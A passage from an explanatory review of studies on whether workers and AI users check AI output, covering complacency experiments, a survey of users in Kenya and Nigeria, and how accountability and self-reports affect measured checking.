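| Posts for a clothing shop | 0.30 | 75% (opening hours), 60% (shipping) |
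| Summary of customer reviews, judged by retail employees | 0.20 | 70% |
| Email for a car dealer | 0.29 | 40% |

Complacency did not predict whether participants accepted the two correct posts. Participants who scored low on it were therefore better at rejecting errors without also rejecting more correct posts, which is what genuine checking should do.

The evidence for accountability itself is weaker. The regressions appear to use how accountable participants said they felt, not their assigned group. If so, they have the same weakness as the comparison between pilots who did and did not feel accountable, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and be less complacent. Accountability had no significant direct link with accepting errors in any of the three experiments. The link was only indirect, through complacency, and for the shipping post the direct estimate had the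 opposite sign and was twice as large as the indirect one. The simplest test would be to compare the share of errors that each assigned group accepted, but the article does not report those figures.

The instructions also differed in more than accountability, because one group read that it had to check thoroughly and the other that a basic check would do. Some participants may simply have done as much checking as they thought the job required.

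The later experiments suggest why checking may be harder in a busy office. When participants had to imagine a complicated refund procedure and several urgent tasks at once, each one-point drop in felt accountability raised complacency by 0.37, compared with 0.14 or less under lighter conditions. In another experiment, complacent participants were less willing to check an AI's appointment schedule if their work was closely tied to a team's, but not if they worked independently. Le and Kunz suggest that people in teams expect someone else to catch mistakes.

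The last experiment compared two ways of judging employees who handled a warranty claim. Some participants read that the company would judge whether they had followed its review procedure, and others that it would judge the results, including customer satisfaction. Complacency predicted a tendency to trust wrong AI output only in the first group, so Le and Kunz recommend judging employees on results. But the average tendency did not differ significantly between the groups, so judging people on results changed which participants were inclined to trust wrong output without clearly reducing that tendency overall.

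### Whether people check, and how many sources they use

In an online survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) measured how often people checked AI output separately from how many sources they consulted, since a person who checks regularly may consult only one. Their paper, *Alignment Debt*, is named after their term for the extra work that falls on users when an AI system does not suit their language, culture, internet connection, need for reliable information or way of asking questions. The respondents were mostly young and highly educated, and 19% were students, so the survey does not cover only people at work.

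Altogether, 84.6% said they checked AI answers against an outside source, most often Google. The figure was 91.5% among those who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, and 80.8% among the rest. People with slow or weak internet connections reported checking slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Oyemike and colleagues suggest that a poor connection makes it harder both to get an answer and to check it.

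The survey grouped the problems into four types. The pattern is different for the number of types that respondents reported, and the table shows how both measures varied with it.

| Types of problem reported | Respondents | Said they checked | Average number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 254 | 82.3% | 1.48 |
| Two | 103 | 88.3% | 1.64 |
| Three | 22 | 95.5% | 1.95 |
| Four | 6 | 66.7% | 3.50 |

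The six people with all four types of problem were the least likely to say that they checked, yet they named the most sources. The typical respondent in each of the other groups named one. A group of six illustrates the difference between the measures but establishes little else. The overall correlation between types of problem and number of sources was weak, at 0.147. Part of it may come from the questionnaire, because respondents chose their problems from a list, and someone who ticks many boxes in one list may tick many in the next.

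Neither measure shows how well anyone checks. For example, a student who glances at three websites once a month uses more sources than a lawyer who looks up every statute in the Gazette. Oyemike and colleagues also did not ask whether respondents had to justify their work to anyone, so the survey cannot show whether either measure is related to accountability.

### Why people with more to answer for may report more checking

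How researchers ask about checking can greatly change the answers they get. More than four in five people in this survey said that they checked, but in the survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described their critical thinking in their own words, at most 43% mentioned consulting outside or cited sources. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but it is also easier for people to tick a box than to describe a check they made.

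Oyemike and colleagues warn that respondents may overstate careful behaviour such as verification. This is a particular problem for research on accountability, because the people who are most accountable also have the most reason to appear careful. Suppose that 60% of workers check, whether or not they answer to clients. If half of the non-checkers with clients claim to check, but only a fifth of the other non-checkers do, then 80% of workers with clients will say they check, compared with 68% of the others. Accountability will seem to increase checking by 12 percentage points when it has only increased false claims of checking. Some respondents may also sincerely believe that they checked when they did not, like the pilots who remembered cues that they had not seen.

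Even accurate self-reports would not show that accountability makes people check more, because people with more to answer for often have different skills and tasks. A lawyer answers to clients and courts, but has also had years of training in finding the law and can consult an official text. A marketing assistant has no comparable training or source for checking whether a slogan will appeal to customers. If the lawyer checks more, the reason could be accountability, training or access to an official text.

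### Records that could test the reports

Employers could learn more by comparing what staff say with records of their work. An edit history shows what someone changed between the AI's draft and the final document. A researcher would have to separate factual corrections from changes of wording, or an adviser who rewrote drafts to hide the use of AI would look like a thorough checker. A log of opened sources could show whether a lawyer consulted a statute before sending a letter or only after the client queried it. The log would not include telephone calls or printed books, so a short log does not prove that someone failed to check.

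Records of overruled advice are useful only if someone determines whether the advice was right. Suppose two employees each receive 100 AI answers, 10 of them wrong. One rejects 9 wrong answers and 2 right ones, and the other rejects 3 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Both have overruled the AI 11 times and may sincerely say that they check everything. To tell them apart, an expert would have to review a sample of the accepted answers as well as the rejected ones, because nobody files a complaint about an error they didn't notice.

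These records could also help separate the effect of accountability from the effects of skill and task. A firm could choose drafts at random, tell staff before they start that a partner will question them about those drafts, and compare the records with those for the same people's other drafts. Staff who know the firm is logging their work may check more on every draft, so the comparison might understate the effect of the partner's questions.

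None of the three studies had records of this kind. Some of Abdulhamid and colleagues' interviewees showed their prompt histories or shared examples of AI output, but the researchers used these only as background to the interviews. Le and Kunz call for field experiments with firms and analysis of the firms' operational data. Oyemike and colleagues want future surveys to compare answers with logs of behaviour.

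### One agreement and one conflict with the experiments

In both the reports and the experiments, people who know about an AI's errors tend to check more. In the recruitment experiment *Check the box!*, participants who had read a warning about errors opened more pages about the applicants for one of the two posts. In the alignment debt survey, people who complained of unreliable answers were more likely to say that they checked. The survey alone cannot show that knowing about errors leads people to check, since people who check also discover more errors. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who received the warning.

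The interviews and the recruitment experiment give conflicting evidence on whether having to answer for a decision is enough to make people check AI output. The business owners and employees in Kenya and Nigeria said that they checked because clients might challenge them. In the experiment, reminding participants of their responsibility and telling them to expect questions had no significant effect on logged checking. A paying client may matter more than an unnamed questioner. The difference may also be that the interviewees already knew how AI could fail, while the participants who read the reminder had received no warning. Or the interviewees may have given the explanation that made them sound most professional, and only records of their work could rule that out.
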